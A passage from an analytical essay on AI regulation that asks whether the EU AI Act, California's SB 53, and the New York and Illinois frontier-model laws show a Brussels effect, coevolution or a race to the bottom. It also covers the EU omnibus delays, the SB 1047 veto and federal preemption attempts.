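There is much less evidence that governments have copied the EU. Commentators often cite South Korea's AI law as an example of EU influence because it passed a few months after the EU's and has special rules for "high-impact" AI. But the legal scholar Marco Almada points out in Network Law Review that South Korea's law and Japan's AI bill both avoid the EU's stricter requirements. CEPA, another Washington think tank, found that Peru stood out for following the EU's approach and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Canada's bill has since died, and Brazil's was still before its legislature in May 2026, according to AI Governance Handbook's *International Regulation*.

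CSIS prefers the term "coevolution" to "Brussels effect" because many of the same people helped shape the American and European rules. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio publicly supported California's SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill than SB 53, then led work on the EU Code's technical safety measures. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped lead the Code's work on transparency and co-wrote the report that California used as the basis for SB 53. The same few companies also lobbied both governments. This overlap explains why the duties look alike and makes it hard to say which government influenced the other.

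### Whether SB 53 is a California effect

Within the United States, SB 53 has had a clear de jure effect, since two other large states now have laws modelled on it. Davis Wright Tremaine say the three laws together amount to a de facto national standard, because developers operate in these states as well as elsewhere in the country. In *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, Dunne (2026) likewise expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, as some did with the GDPR.

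Developers will probably follow California's SB 53 nationwide, because complying only in California would save them almost nothing. People in Ohio can read a safety framework that a developer has posted for California. But the law may not change much. Brookings notes that much of SB 53 codifies what large developers already claimed to do, and the legislature said the same in the law itself. Developers can now be fined for breaking promises that used to be voluntary, which matters, but most of them didn't need a new kind of safety test to comply.

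The comparison with California's car rules is also imperfect. Carmakers in Detroit and Japan built cleaner cars to sell in California, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there, so OpenAI is obeying its home government when it follows SB 53. The laws in New York and Illinois are a better test of market power, but their main requirements haven't taken effect yet.

Lobbying has followed much the same pattern Vogel described, but the motive is different. OpenAI has endorsed the three states' framework as the basis for a national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Vogel's manufacturers wanted to impose their costs on rivals that sold only at home, but OpenAI has few such rivals at the frontier and more to gain from avoiding fifty different state laws.

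### The EU's postponed rules

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a package known as the AI omnibus. The rules for high-risk systems such as hiring software were due to apply in August 2026 but will now begin on 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

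These changes didn't delay the duties for general-purpose models, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on schedule. If the EU had wanted to attract model developers, it would have loosened those duties first. The companies that benefit from the delay mostly build or sell AI for particular uses.

The delay was partly for practical reasons. The technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late, and so were many of the national authorities. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their contact point would be, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

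Fears about competitiveness also slowed the Act's implementation, according to a New York Times investigation based on more than 20 interviews and summarised by Uuk. The Commission's leaders hadn't decided whether to tighten AI rules further, because doing so could be costly if other countries didn't follow. A government that holds back for this reason is responding to its rivals' rules, even though it hasn't loosened its own. Among recent decisions about AI law, this one comes closest to what the competition argument predicts.

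American pressure may have contributed too. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, writes that objections from the US government, and similar ones from European companies and politicians, led the Commission to consider pausing the Act. If the Commission gave way to US demands, trade threats would explain the delay better than fear that companies would leave for places with looser laws.

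### The veto of SB 1047

SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. Developers of these models would have needed the ability to shut them down completely. Early drafts extended this requirement to copies and modified versions, and no developer of an open-weight model could have met it. Meta and other supporters of open release argued that the bill would make publishing weights too risky.

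Legislators amended the bill in response to that argument before it reached the governor, Gavin Newsom. The final version required developers to shut down only the copies they controlled and made anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a model responsible for the result. The original developer could still have faced a lawsuit over harm from cheaper modifications, so many supporters of open release continued to oppose the bill.

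When Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, he objected mainly that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. Taken at face value, this is a reason for a law that covers more models. He also praised California's many AI companies and warned against stifling innovation, but he didn't mention open weights or cite looser rules in other states or countries. He said that California might be justified in acting alone.

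The governor may have feared losing companies without saying so, and SB 53, the law he signed a year after the veto, was much less strict. It has no shutdown requirement, doesn't regulate data centres and leaves outside audits optional. But California had no law on frontier models before SB 53, so the state rejected a strict proposal rather than loosening existing rules.

### Washington's attempts to override the states

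Federal officials have made the clearest attempts to loosen existing rules. In 2025 Congress considered barring states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the idea. That December, Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding. Dunne says the order led Colorado, Utah and Texas to narrow or roll back legislation. It didn't stop New York or Illinois from going ahead with theirs, and in August 2026 KPMG thought it was still unclear whether the federal government would challenge the three state frontier laws.

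In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to prevent states from regulating how companies develop models. It also asked Congress to stop states from holding developers liable when other people misuse their models, according to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*. The second proposal would particularly help open-weight developers, because they can't stop misuse once people have downloaded the weights.

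Officials justified these moves by citing the need to beat China and the burden of complying with many state laws at once. They seldom argued that China's rules were looser. The government was therefore competing with China's industry rather than trying to match its laws, and it might have taken the same position if China had regulated AI more strictly. It was also not trying to keep developers from moving to China, which few American companies could realistically do. These moves are a poor example of a race to the bottom, although another government could still respond by loosening its own rules.

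Overriding state laws doesn't always weaken regulation. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a June 2026 draft bill that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years but write much of the states' approach into federal law. By September, senators were negotiating a bill that would override state laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If that power covered open-weight releases, American developers would face a stricter rule than any of the three states or the EU now imposes.

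All three states let developers comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard, but Illinois accepts one only if it requires audits at least as rigorous as the state's own. Congress could still override this condition.

### Whether there is a Brussels effect for AI

Scholars disagree about how far the AI Act will spread and whether the world would benefit if it did. Crum contrasts the Brussels effect with experimentalist governance, in which governments that face the same uncertain problem each try their own solution, watch one another's results and copy what seems to work. Under this theory, no single government sets the standard, and the EU and other governments learn equally from one another.

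Crum gives several reasons to expect this with AI. Its risks are less well understood than those of earlier digital technologies, so governments have more to learn. Companies may welcome some regulation because it helps customers trust their products. The AI Act also sets more procedures than fixed standards, so other governments have less to copy. Crum wrote in August 2025, before most of the newer laws existed, and was judging what was likely rather than measuring what had happened.

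The American laws fit the theory well. New York borrowed from California, Illinois borrowed from both and tried out audits, and EU negotiators had looked at Biden's order. However, the theory is hard to disprove, because it can explain convergence as governments learning from one another and divergence as governments facing different conditions. Crum also treats the two theories as points on a spectrum, with the Brussels effect at one extreme, so partial copying fits somewhere on it too.

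In *The Brussels Side-Effect*, Almada and Radu (2024) expected the AI Act to spread, but worried that a country copying it might believe it had protected rights such as privacy or fair treatment when it hadn't. The EU based the Act on its product safety laws, which work well for preventing injuries from faulty machines but less well for protecting such rights. Almada and Radu also feared that the EU would push for the same approach in the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which could otherwise have done more for human rights.

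Their prediction about the Act's spread looks too confident so far, and Almada's later article says there is no definitive answer yet. But they were right to ask which parts of a law other governments would copy. The duties that the EU and the American states share mostly address physical and financial catastrophe, and the states have left out the EU's concern with fundamental rights.

Charles Mok, a research scholar at Stanford, argues in the November 2025 essay *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* that the effect is weaker for AI than it was for privacy. The effect relied on foreign companies wanting access to the European market, while the United States and China now compete through subsidies and export controls. Many countries also want their own AI models and their own rules for them. Mok thinks the EU should build alliances and help set international standards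 rather than wait for its market to spread its laws. He doesn't test the argument against what particular companies or legislatures did.

The EU may also have weakened its own case, since other governments are less likely to copy a law that it keeps postponing. Before the omnibus, Csernatoni (2025) warned in *The EU’s AI Power Play* that a turn towards deregulation would damage the EU's credibility as a source of global rules.

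Evidence about companies is thin on both sides. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, cites data on almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of those that mentioned the AI Act were based outside the EU, but a company can mention a law without changing anything because of it, and many of these companies may simply sell in Europe. On the other side, *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that only Mistral, a French company, referred to the Act in its privacy documents, but privacy policies are unlikely to describe safety tests or training compute.

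### Which duties are tightening

Governments are tightening the duties to disclose safety practices and report incidents, and New York is preparing to enforce them. The state opened its registration site for large developers on 10 November 2026 (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). A week later, its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

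Governments are diverging on outside audits and on how powerful a model must be before the law applies. New York may move closer to Illinois on audits, since a proposed successor to the RAISE Act would require them from state-licensed firms. The proposal might also limit developers' computing power (StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026)). The EU has loosened its timetable for high-risk uses, but no government considered here has repealed a safety duty on frontier developers to match a more lenient rival.

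Governments have done little to adopt the rule that would matter most for open weights, a requirement that a model pass a safety test before anyone may publish it. New York removed its version before the bill became law, and the US Senate's version is still a draft.
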